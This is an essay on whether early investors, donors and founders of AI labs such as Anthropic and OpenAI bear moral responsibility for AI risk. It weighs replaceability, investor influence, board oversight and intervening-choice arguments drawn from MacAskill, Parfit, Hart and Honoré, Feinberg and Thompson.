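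MacAskill replies that people can be wrong about what their commitments require. If a campaigner against climate change cares about the climate, and a salary from an oil company would let her do far more for it, integrity would require her to drop her feeling that she could never work there. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but used his earnings to support Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity than he would have by refusing the work. Tallinn could defend his investment in Anthropic in a similar way, but he would then be arguing that it did good, which is a different defence from saying that it changed nothing.

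### Jobs that someone else would fill

MacAskill has also given the fullest defence of replaceability as a moral argument. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company to give most of her salary away. The company would have filled the post anyway, so her taking the job adds little or nothing to its emissions. It may even reduce them slightly, because she cares about the climate and the typical applicant doesn't. Her choice leaves nobody worse off and helps the people her donations reach. MacAskill compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

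MacAskill doesn't use this argument to defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even for someone who would give away all the pay. For less extreme jobs, he asks whether the person would do more harm than her replacement would have. If she would, he thinks the job can still be justified, but only if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater than the harm.

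The comparison with Schindler is awkward for founders because he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have, while they hired the best researchers they could find and tried to build the most capable systems. The better a founder is at this, the less likely someone else would have done it as well or as quickly. An investor who supplies only money is easier to replace, so the excuse works better for Tallinn than for Dario Amodei.

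This reply is weaker for a donor than for an investor. MacAskill thinks a philanthropist is much harder to replace than a charity's employee, because plenty of people want the employee's job but few would give the philanthropist's money away if she didn't. So a donor who funds something no one else will can't say that someone else would have done it, while an investor in a popular funding round often can.

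MacAskill also limits his paper to what a person has most reason to do if she wants to help others. He does not discuss who is to blame, so someone could accept everything he says about Sophie and still think her employer's victims are entitled to ask her to explain herself.

### Two investors who would each have paid for everything

The excuse leads to a strange result when several people are ready to do the same thing. Suppose a lab needs $10 million to open. Two investors, Ana and Ben, put in $5 million each. Each would have paid the full $10 million if the other had pulled out, and no one else is interested. The lab goes on to do an amount of harm, H. The difference each of them made is the harm that happened minus the harm that would have happened otherwise:

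Ana alone: H − H = 0

Ben alone: H − H = 0

Ana and Ben together: H − 0 = H

If we judge each investor only by the difference his own investment made, neither did any harm, although there would have been no harm if neither had invested. A reckless investor could then clear himself of blame by finding another who was just as reckless.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows why it is a mistake to split the harm and give each investor half. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten people on his own. If everyone gets an equal share of the credit, he should join, because a fifth of a hundred lives is twenty. But the other four would save the miners without him, so if he joined, ten people would die and no one extra would be saved.

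Parfit keeps the rule that I harm someone only if they would have been better off had I acted differently, but he rejects the assumption that an act can be wrong only because of its own effects. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes him worse off. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that they acted wrongly because together they killed him.

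He defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes people who had nothing to do with the harm, and his example is Fred Astaire. In the lab case, the group is Ana and Ben, and each can have acted wrongly by taking part.

Parfit's examples also suggest when the excuse does work. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking poison, but before it takes effect Y kills him painlessly. If Y would have killed him anyway, X and Y both belong to the group that together harms him. But if Y kills him only because he is already dying, and as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life, Parfit says that Y does nothing wrong, because without X's poison Y would have left the man alone. By the same reasoning, an investor has an excuse if they join a round only because the lab is going ahead regardless and they hope to do some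 good there. An investor who would willingly have funded the whole lab doesn't have this excuse, even if many others were ready to fund it.

The group view has trouble, though, with people who wait in reserve. If a third investor, Carl, would have paid the $10 million had both Ana and Ben refused, the lab would have existed even without them. The smallest group then has to include Carl, although he was never asked and did nothing. This problem matters because people who plead replaceability nearly always have someone like Carl in mind. *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) makes a more sweeping objection, that groups defined in this way make nobody worse off even in the cases that led Parfit to define them. That might be true of Ana and Ben, because if they had not both invested, most likely one of them still would have, and the lab would have opened anyway.

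Parfit gave up the group view within a few years. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. To decide whom to blame, we should ask what each person intended and had reason to believe. Two gunmen who know nothing of each other have each attempted murder, and it would be fair to punish each as a murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would fire. If each was certain that the other would fire anyway, we have to ask why he fired too. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter, also argues against the group view. It holds that intentions separate wrongful acts from permissible ones in such cases and are relevant to who may have to pay compensation.

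On this view, what Ana knew matters a great deal. If she didn't know that Ben would have paid for everything, then for all she knew, the lab depended on her, and his willingness to pay doesn't excuse her. Lepora and Goodin say something similar about the back-up assassin. If she did know, she should still have considered the chance that Ben would refuse if she refused. Parfit argues that when refusing can't make things worse, and there is the slightest chance that enough other people will refuse too, each person ought to refuse. But this argument no longer applies if refusing might do harm, for instance by leaving Ben in sole charge.

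Another approach is to ask what actually caused the lab to exist and ignore what would have caused it otherwise. Parfit mentions the view that a cause doesn't have to be necessary for its effect, as long as it was sufficient and actually operated. He cites the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who thought that the usual test of whether the effect would have happened anyway fails when there are two sufficient causes. Ana's $5 million and Ben's were sufficient only together, and each was a necessary part of the sum that paid for the lab. So both investors caused it to exist. Carl's money was a back-up that would have been sufficient but was never spent, so he did not cause the lab to exist.

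Most people would say this about who funded the lab, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, because people can cause harm innocently. Parfit gives a harder case to show that motives still matter. A man is about to cross a desert. Y poisons his water bottle, then Z makes a hole in it, and the man dies of thirst. Z seems to have killed him, but if Z made the hole to save him from the poison, hoping he would reach an oasis in time, we would say that Z was trying to save his life.

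The causal account seems right about who paid for the lab, and Parfit's later view seems right about how to assign blame for it. Neither view excuses Ana merely because someone else was rich and willing to fund the lab.

### Why a replacement is seldom exact

Ana's case is tidier than real ones, because she could be certain of being replaced. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when a great deal depends on them. A nuclear engineer who disregarded every one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe would be a menace. Suppose an investor is 95 per cent sure that someone else would fund a lab if she didn't, and that the lab adds one chance in a thousand of killing all eight billion people alive. (Both figures are invented.) If she stays out, the expected number of deaths falls by:

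0.05 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000

Even if a founder or early funder was 95 per cent replaceable, the remaining 5 per cent is still very serious when the danger is this large, so being replaceable is a weaker excuse than it sounds.

The replacement may also come later. If another founder would have started a similar lab a year afterwards, the first founder brought it forward by a year. That will seem unimportant to someone who thinks AI is safe, but several of the founders and funders believed the world needed time to prepare.

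A replacement is also unlikely to be equally good at the work or equally careful. A less able founder might have made slower progress, which would have been safer, and a more careless one might have taken greater risks. So we can't tell from replaceability alone whether a particular person's involvement made things better or worse. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that had helped to popularise the argument, partly retreated from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It said that someone who is a good fit for a job is probably not especially replaceable, and that nobody should be confident that their impact is small without much more detailed analysis.

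Finally, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticises the habit of comparing a person only with whoever would have taken her place. The replacement would have left a job of his own, someone else would have filled that one, and so on. The same is true of money. If Ana had stayed out, Ben would have had to find another $5 million. Because she invested, he could spend that money on something else, and she has in effect helped to pay for whatever he chose, whether another AI company or a hospital. The sums above gave her a difference of zero because they counted only the harm done by the first lab.

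### Credit as well as blame

If replaceability removes blame for bad results, it must also remove credit for good ones. MacAskill accepts this. If Sophie worked for a charity and saved ten lives a week, but the next-best applicant would have saved nine, he would credit her with one. Parfit agrees about the principle. Suppose I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and I know that someone else will certainly save the life if I don't. He says I should save the arm, because saving the first person's life would not benefit them in the sense that matters.

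An investor can't say that a lab would have existed without him and also take credit for what it has achieved. If Anthropic would have found the money anyway, it would presumably have done its safety research anyway. Tallinn could consistently say that the company would still have existed but would have been less careful if others had funded it. He would then be claiming to have made a difference, so he would need evidence for that and would have to count any harm he added, such as making the company look safer than it was.

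The same goes for his critics. Anyone who blames early funders because their money was decisive must also accept that it was decisive for whatever good the labs have done.

If Tallinn had not invested and another investor had put in the same money on the same day, that investor would now own his very valuable stake in Anthropic. So if he was as replaceable as he says, the main effect of his investment was that he got this fortune instead of someone else, and the most important thing to judge him on is what he does with it.

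## The defence that cautious investors are better than indifferent ones

Tallinn's defence is partly that he made no difference. For years he has also argued that if an AI lab is going to exist anyway, people who fear AI should own some of it.

An investor who takes this view hopes to hold shares that an indifferent investor would otherwise own. She also hopes to argue for caution as a shareholder or director, since managers may listen to her more than they would to a protester. If the company does well, she hopes to spend the profit on making AI safer. These hopes can conflict, because once she sells her shares to pay for safety research, she no longer has a say in the company.

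Open Philanthropy gave its money to a non-profit and stood to earn nothing, so its case rested almost entirely on having a say.

### The reasons for the OpenAI grant

The grant began when OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a partnership, and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership.

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with any company that was openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the field, and employed some of the best researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that safety researchers would need somewhere to work on the most advanced systems, that worries about AI would seem more respectable if a leading lab shared them, and that leading labs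 would help shape policy once transformative AI was near.

Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was much larger than any it had made to groups that worked only on reducing AI risk. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and would have far more influence than such groups. It also distrusted its own plans for anything more than ten years away, and preferred to be well placed to react. It said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

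The argument for the grant was right about OpenAI's importance, which ChatGPT made obvious within six years. But it also depended on the donor having influence once OpenAI was important, and OpenAI needed a donor's goodwill less as its importance grew.

Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director, and planned to visit about once a week. He expected to press for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. This programme was modest, and did not include slowing down or refusing money from investors who might want OpenAI to hurry.

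When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement remaining between them, though it said it would not be surprised by new ones.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties beyond those with the Amodeis. Christiano lived in the same house, and like Dario Amodei he was advising Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy thought its informal relationships with OpenAI staff would help by making communication easier. But it had relied largely on its technical advisors in judging that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs, and at least two of its technical advisors worked there. It didn't say which advisors it had relied on, and the judgement was correct. Even when the conflict of interest is disclosed, though, a funder who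 lives with the people he is funding will find it harder to tell them they have gone wrong.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, before deciding whether to renew. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI's leaders still shared its concerns. It would renew only if OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or if Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. These were good questions, but nobody outside Open Philanthropy could make it publish the answers.

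### From "displace money that doesn't care" to "Plan A failed"

Tallinn offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research, which was closer to what OpenAI had originally requested. He met Amodei and others there regularly, but in the end gave OpenAI nothing. His policy as an investor was different. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023. By then he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups.

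He explained the policy more fully in an interview with the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu, recorded after the release of GPT-4. He said he invested to have a voice in AI companies and to displace investors who didn't care, but was always a small investor because he tried not to accelerate the companies.

This describes his 1 per cent of DeepMind well enough, but it is hard to reconcile with his investment in Anthropic, where he led the first round. The policy itself also has a problem, because an investor who buys 1 per cent of a company displaces only 1 per cent of the indifferent money. If her money replaces other investors' money, the company gets no more than it would have had anyway, and she can invest as much as she likes without speeding it up. Staying small limits the damage only if her money adds to theirs, in which case she isn't displacing anyone.

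Displacement also doesn't last, because a start-up that succeeds soon needs more money than worried investors have. By April 2023 Google had put $300 million into Anthropic, more than twice the Series A. At best, Tallinn and Moskovitz kept other investors out briefly at the start. That might have mattered, since a company forms its habits early. But Tallinn has since said he thinks Anthropic's founders did not want the profit motive of venture capitalists to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, the founders were already cautious and chose investors who shared their caution.

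By the time he spoke to Semafor, Tallinn thought the strategy, his "Plan A," had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn complained that people who were worried in private avoided doing anything about it in public.

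He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than any other lab he had seen, and he believed it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he was no longer sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

### Investing in what one fears

Tallinn kept investing. Replying to Ellen's post in 2025, he described his policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed similar policies, and that he was open to improving his own. His description no longer mentioned displacing indifferent money or having a voice, and his defence now rested mostly on spending the profits on safety.

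He asked anyone suggesting improvements to bear in mind that Anthropic hadn't needed his money, that he gives away more as he gets richer, and that his gifts are needed more if AI progresses faster.

The cleverest of these points is that AI shares can insure an investor against the rapid progress she fears, much as a bet on bad weather can insure a farmer. The shares should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent.

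Suppose a donor has $1 million to invest before giving it away, and fast and slow progress are equally likely. Ordinary shares would double either way. AI shares would be worth $4 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, so on average they do no better than ordinary shares. Now suppose that each million dollars given to safety does 3 units of good if progress is fast but only 1 if it is slow. (All the numbers are invented.) The expected good is:

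Ordinary shares: ½ × 2 × 3 + ½ × 2 × 1 = 4

AI shares: ½ × 4 × 3 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 6

So the AI shares do 50% more good, although they earn no more on average. That is a reason to own them even if the investor has no influence over the company. But it holds only if buying them doesn't make fast progress more likely, which is why Tallinn needs his claim that the founders would have found the money anyway.

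It also requires that she can sell in time, which is hardest when progress is fast and she needs the money most. Another commenter asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, and whether he would be able to before it was too late. Tallinn agreed that this was a big constraint and that his policy "does not work too well" if dangerous AI arrives very soon. If the donor in the example can sell only half her AI shares before the money stops being useful, the expected good falls to ½ × 2 × 3 = 3, and ordinary shares would have been better.

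### Why Wei Dai said no

Wei Dai had the chance to follow the same policy. Anthropic invited him to invest in its first round, which valued the company at $1 billion. By the summer of 2025 it was planning a round at $170 billion, so $100,000 invested at the start might have become as much as $17 million on paper, before dilution by new shares. Dai could have given that to safety research.

He refused mostly because he didn't want to suggest to other people that starting another lab was a good idea, or that he thought Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. By his account, Anthropic had invited a number of people from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which take AI risk seriously, to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He also didn't want to add to the risk, and he feared that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour when he thought or spoke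 about it.

Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted worried people to hold it to account. As he remembers it, though, people like him would have invested through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to pool their money. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have held all the vehicle's votes. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly do this. Dai accepts that, but points out that such a vehicle can also pass the votes through to its investors. If he remembers correctly, Anthropic did not offer its smaller investors the say in its decisions that is supposed to justify investing.

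One commenter thought Dai was being too scrupulous, because Dai could have invested and said publicly that he did not endorse the company, and his money would have been trivial compared with everyone else's. Another argued that early money is harder to replace than late money, and that many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it, so endorsements account for much of the company's value. He also doubted that anyone could call a company bad for the world and stay welcome as an investor.

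Tallinn partly agrees. He has said that the risk of signalling approval gave him pause, and that pointing to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, though he isn't sure it did. In April 2026 he told Hsu that AI leaders who take extinction seriously have more authority with their staff, and that Mark Zuckerberg's enormous pay offers to researchers are some evidence of what it costs a company to dismiss the danger. This makes it more likely that Anthropic did benefit, because if a reputation for caution helps that much in recruiting, Tallinn's name must have helped too.

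On the other hand, Dai's refusal had little effect on anyone else at the time, because he kept it private. He had based his opinion of Dario Amodei's safety views on an unpublished document by Amodei, and he thought it would be bad manners to discuss it in public. The earliest mention of his refusal he could point to was from 2023, about two years later. He avoided lending his name to Anthropic, but an engineer considering a job there in 2021 could not have known about his doubts.

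### Deciding for everyone who thinks alike

Tallinn has a more theoretical worry about his policy, which Dai's refusal brought out. It comes from functional decision theory (FDT). On the usual view, causal decision theory, I should consider only what my own act will cause. Under FDT, I should choose as if my choice determined what everyone who reasons as I do will choose.

On the usual view, an investor who can easily be replaced by others like her has little reason to refuse to invest. But under functional decision theory (FDT), if they all think alike, her refusal goes with theirs, and together they might make a real difference. Tallinn granted that, from this point of view, it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it. He later said that he uses "FDT" loosely, to mean thinking about policies for people like himself instead of individual acts, and that he thinks Dai is plausibly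 one of those people.

Dai's own refusal had prompted the concession, but he didn't want this support. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that human decisions are hardly linked in the way FDT requires, because people differ in their tolerance of risk, their ethical beliefs and their opinions of one another, and nobody follows a clean decision procedure. He suspected that if anyone worked out the mathematics, a person's choices would turn out to be linked to those of hardly anyone but copies of that person in other possible universes.

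Suppose five worried investors are considering a lab that will open unless all five refuse. Let r be the chance that any other investor refuses if Ana, one of the five, does, and assume that the other four decide independently of one another once she has decided. If Ana refuses, the chance that the lab fails to open is r^4. That is about 66 per cent if r is 0.9, because the investors think very much alike, but only about 6 per cent if r is 0.5. Moderate similarity between the investors therefore isn't enough to make stopping the lab likely when all five must refuse.

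The one available comparison is discouraging for this defence. Dai and Tallinn were both worried about AI and both had the chance to invest in Anthropic's first round, but they chose differently.

Other readers disagreed with each other. One thought some version of FDT could allow for partial similarity, so that Ana should give some weight to investors who only partly resemble her. Another thought that, under the theory, people can influence only others who also believe in it, so if Ana refuses because of FDT, investors who have never heard of it will go on investing as before.

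Dai seems right that FDT is a weak basis for blaming Tallinn, but one can criticise a policy that several people share without relying on it. Many of the investors knew one another and could have discussed whether to refuse together. Ellen suggested that they should have coordinated to keep another company of this kind from getting started, but admitted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost the investors whatever influence they might have had on them.

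If worried investors all refused to fund the lab, that would be worth what they would give up only if it stopped the lab or delayed it for long. Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised as much money from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. In that case, a collective refusal would have produced the same company with less sympathetic owners and less money for safety research. Even when considering a policy for all worried investors instead of a single investment, Tallinn would still need to know whether the lab would have existed without them.

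### What the seat at OpenAI achieved

Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board for about four years. In that time OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, accepted Microsoft's first billion dollars and built GPT-3. It is hard to name a decision that went differently because he was there. OpenAI had a strong group of safety researchers, but two of them, Amodei and Christiano, were already working there when Open Philanthropy made its grant.

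The partnership ended partly because of the personal ties that were meant to help it. By early 2021 the Amodeis and Christiano had left. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, gave up his seat the same year, when she and her brother were launching a competitor, Anthropic. Ellen reports that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in it. Karnofsky joined Anthropic himself in January 2025.

Open Philanthropy's outlook still had some representation on the board. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked there, became a director in 2021. She and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do this, and OpenAI's investors could not outvote them. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and two of the other three then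 left the board. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became the board's new chairman.

These events count heavily against the argument for taking a seat. The directors had far more formal power than a minority investor has, but they couldn't uphold their decision when employees and the company that supplied OpenAI's computers opposed it. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to restrain the release beforehand.

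Altman's dismissal wasn't a clean test, however. A law firm that investigated it for the new board concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of OpenAI's work. The directors also explained very little to the public and the staff. They might have kept more support if they had dismissed him over a specific danger and explained what it was.

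OpenAI has kept some of its old connections to Open Philanthropy, which once paid for a seat on its board and is now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent, hired Jacob Trefethen to run its grants for health and life sciences, not to oversee AI. Trefethen had led similar work at Coefficient Giving, according to the Associated Press (2026). The foundation also put Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, in charge of what it calls AI resilience.

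### Less and less voice at Anthropic

Tallinn wanted a voice in the companies he invested in, but he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu that he saw the seat as a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work with groups such as the Future of Life Institute. He pressed instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's research institute who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

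Five years after the Series A, Tallinn did not claim much influence over Anthropic. The company had recently held back a very capable model called Mythos from general release, and when Hsu asked whether he had played a part in the decision, Tallinn said not directly. He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and that events now moved so fast that they were hard to follow from out of town. He also said he doesn't think he can make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do.

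Still, the decision about Mythos is some of the best evidence for backing careful people, because it suggests that the character of the people in charge matters even when their investors have no say. Tallinn called it the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves, and he hoped it would ease the pressure on competitors to release everything at once.

A defender could therefore say that a cautious investor does good by choosing which labs to fund, and need not steer them afterwards. This would be a better defence than the one about voice, but Tallinn can't use it while he maintains that Anthropic would have raised the money without him.

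In 2023 Anthropic tried to establish outside control by announcing a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company but can elect some of its directors. The trust is based on the assumption that people with no money at stake are better judges of when to put safety before profit. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the idea that the way to make a company careful is to own part of it.

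### What the profits have paid for

Tallinn has spent a good deal of money on safety, and he has done much better on this part of the defence than on influence. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) committed him to giving a specific amount in each of the next five years. The amount for 2024 was $42 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants, not counting $2 million in overheads and software.

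He has kept giving since the pledge ended. He promised at least $10 million for the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants. Twelve advisers estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation that applied. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the expected total as $34.92 million, more than three times the minimum he had promised. The fund also listed organisations that deserved more than he was giving, in the hope that other donors would help. Some of the money goes to work other than technical research. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that about $15 million of the recommended sum was for applications aimed at fairness, freedom or both.

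These are large sums for the field. Tallinn told Hsu that the world probably spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, though he warned that the figure depends on what is counted. If that estimate is right, giving at his 2024 rate would make up more than a twentieth of the total. He estimated spending on AI infrastructure, energy and training at about $1 trillion a year, over a thousand times the spending on safety.

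But there is little evidence that investing in AI labs paid for these grants. He tied his pledge to the price of ether, and when Ellen asked what limited his giving, he mentioned cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling his holdings. His fund received some money from Google's purchase of DeepMind, but at the reported prices 1 per cent of the company was worth between $4 million and $6.5 million, a small part of what he gave in 2024 alone. His large profit from Anthropic was still unrealised. His record of generous giving makes it more likely that he will give the Anthropic money away too, but it doesn't yet show that funding Anthropic was a good way to pay for safety.

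Tallinn also can't be sure that the grants make AI safer. He told Hsu that nearly every advance in safety soon becomes an advance in AI, because researchers who learn how to understand or control a system often make it more capable. The people who recommend his grants keep returning to this problem. This doesn't make the grants pointless, but a million dollars spent on safety may not offset the risk from a million invested in a lab.

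### Criticising a company one owns

An investor who can't steer a company can still criticise it, and someone who owns part of it might get more attention than an outsider. The commenter who took Dai's side thought investors seldom do this. He said companies implicitly ask their investors not to speak ill of them, and shut out those who do from later funding rounds. An investor who supports strict regulation may also be arguing for a large cut in her own wealth.

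Tallinn is at least a partial exception. After investing in Anthropic, he helped organise the call for a pause, described frontier AI experiments as completely reckless, and said that perhaps nobody should be doing what Anthropic does. He is gentler about Anthropic than about the industry, perhaps because Anthropic deserves it, but he is badly placed to know whether his stake has affected his judgement. When Hsu's colleagues asked him why some clever people dismiss the danger, he cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his job depends on not understanding it. A similar problem applies to an investor with billions of dollars in one company, even an honest one.

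Ellen suggested that if Tallinn suspects a company will do harm but plans to invest because others would fund it anyway, he could publish his worries first. Tallinn agreed that investing can look like approval. About the worries themselves, he said only that he could hardly remember having any about a start-up outside AI. If he was right that Anthropic didn't need his money, he had little to lose by publishing a list of his worries in 2021. Engineers thinking of joining could have read it, and five years later anyone could have checked the company against it.

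## The views that later decision-makers carry the responsibility, or that there is little to answer for

A list like that would have been useful because other people were going to run the company. Since 2021 Anthropic's managers have decided what to build, when to release it and whose money to take. An early funder can admit that his money made a difference and still say that the people who made those decisions carry the responsibility. Or he can say that the labs have done more good than harm, so no one has much to answer for.

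### Choices that break the chain

Lawyers call a later choice of this kind a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between what someone did and the harm. Hart and Honoré gave the best-known account of it in 1959. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes their rule that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The rule applies if the second person means to exploit the situation and isn't acting together with the first. In 2007 the House of Lords relied on this idea when it ruled that a man who supplied a drug to an addict had not legally caused the addict's death, because the addict had injected himself and nobody had pressured him to do it.

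The rule rests on the idea that if I control what I do, the act is mine and can't also be yours. Ordinary people seem to reason similarly. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on recent psychology experiments and concludes that Hart and Honoré's principle about choice is well founded as a description of how people judge causes.

OpenAI's history seems to fit the rule well. Musk and Open Philanthropy together gave it $68 million. Microsoft then invested $13 billion from 2019 to 2023, about 190 times as much, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company was aiming for a return of $92 billion. Microsoft knew what it was buying, invested freely, and wanted a profit, which was not Open Philanthropy's reason for giving. At Anthropic, the $6 billion from Amazon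 and Google in 2023 was nearly 50 times the Series A.

The size of these later sums matters less than one might think, because causation isn't a fixed quantity to be shared out. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* describes a man who pays a gunman to kill his enemy. The gunman contributes as much to the death as he would have if the killing had been his own idea. Likewise, Microsoft's $13 billion doesn't make Open Philanthropy's $30 million any less of a cause. The defence depends on Microsoft having chosen freely, and it would be just as strong if Microsoft had invested a tenth as much.

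The rule also doesn't cover people who act together. Altman and his colleagues wanted Microsoft's money, and Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI accepted the first billion dollars, so they can't treat Microsoft as an unrelated party that came along later. Thiel has a better claim to the defence, since he had stopped investing in DeepMind more than a year before Google bought it.

### When the later choice was the one to expect

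The philosopher Joel Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another to act voluntarily. He thought that the more expectable a later act is, the less it breaks the connection with what came before, even if the act is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond*, which defends his approach, uses "expectable" for both the sort of thing people generally do and unusual behaviour that the first person had special reason to expect.

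Courts have sometimes reached the result Feinberg would want. In a 1970 case, young offenders vandalised yachts while a British government department had them on an outing to the seaside. They acted of their own accord, but the vandalism was fairly predictable, and the court held the department responsible for the damage.

Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI because it thought the lab might become extraordinarily important. A donor who expects that has good reason to expect a large company to want a stake. Tallinn had even more reason to expect this by 2021, since he had seen Google buy DeepMind and Microsoft invest in OpenAI.

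But being able to expect what someone will do can't be enough to make you responsible for it. A university that teaches machine learning can expect some of its graduates to join reckless companies, and few people would hold it responsible for what they do there. Feinberg also considered how much prompting the second person needed. If the slightest prompt was enough, that person's own character explains most of what they did. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to the case of a woman who poured acid over her sleeping former lover. He endured months of pain and treatment, and sought euthanasia in Belgium only after doctors had ruled out any improvement. The jury did not convict her of murder, but the article argues that his death was at least as much her doing as his.

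Microsoft's interest in AI was easy to predict, but Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to a non-profit put no pressure on the company to invest $13 billion. Microsoft's own ambitions explain the investment far better than the grant does. On Feinberg's approach, Open Philanthropy therefore keeps some responsibility for what followed, but probably not much.

Founders of a rival lab have a harder time using this defence. *Causation in the Law* suggests that someone who gives others a reason to do harm bears more of the risk than someone who merely gives them an opportunity. Open Philanthropy's money gave OpenAI an opportunity, while competition from OpenAI and Anthropic gave other labs a reason to hurry. If the danger comes mainly from the race, those who entered it have more to answer for than those who only provided money, even though every competitor was free to slow down.

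### Founders who made the later choices too

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis still run the labs they helped to start, so the defence that later decision-makers carry the responsibility barely applies to them. Amodei can't say that other people's free choices separate him from what Anthropic does now, because he made many of the choices himself. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 but later started another lab.

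These founders now warn about the race themselves. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the development of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. Altman also argued for pacing development, and accepted that AI might escape human control. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's limits depend on the whole industry agreeing to them. She thinks a warning must at some point lead a company to act differently.

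Amodei could reply that competition leaves him no choice. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, says that officials who claim they had no choice usually mean only that they didn't choose the options they had. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for what he does, though it would be unfair to blame him for not saving both. Amodei is in a weaker position than the captain because he helped create the competition that now limits him.

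### Too many people to blame anyone

So many people work on a modern AI system that it can seem arbitrary to blame any of them. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to what an organisation does, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

He doesn't think this excuses everyone. Describing the result more exactly often makes it easier to find who is responsible. It may be impossible to name who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to find out who neglected the usual safety precautions. Nobody in particular caused "the risk from AI" either, but particular people decided to publish the 2020 paper on how language models improve with size, and particular people released ChatGPT without first telling OpenAI's board.

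Thompson accepts that this has limits, because the harm can be far greater than anything individuals can fairly answer for. He therefore looks at how people designed the organisation. Someone who set up a faulty structure, or who had the knowledge and power to repair it and didn't, may be responsible for harm it could foreseeably cause.

On this view, the founders who put a company so dependent on Microsoft under a non-profit board share responsibility for the board's failure to make Altman's dismissal last, even if they never made a reckless decision about a model. A small investor with no say in the structure is much less responsible.

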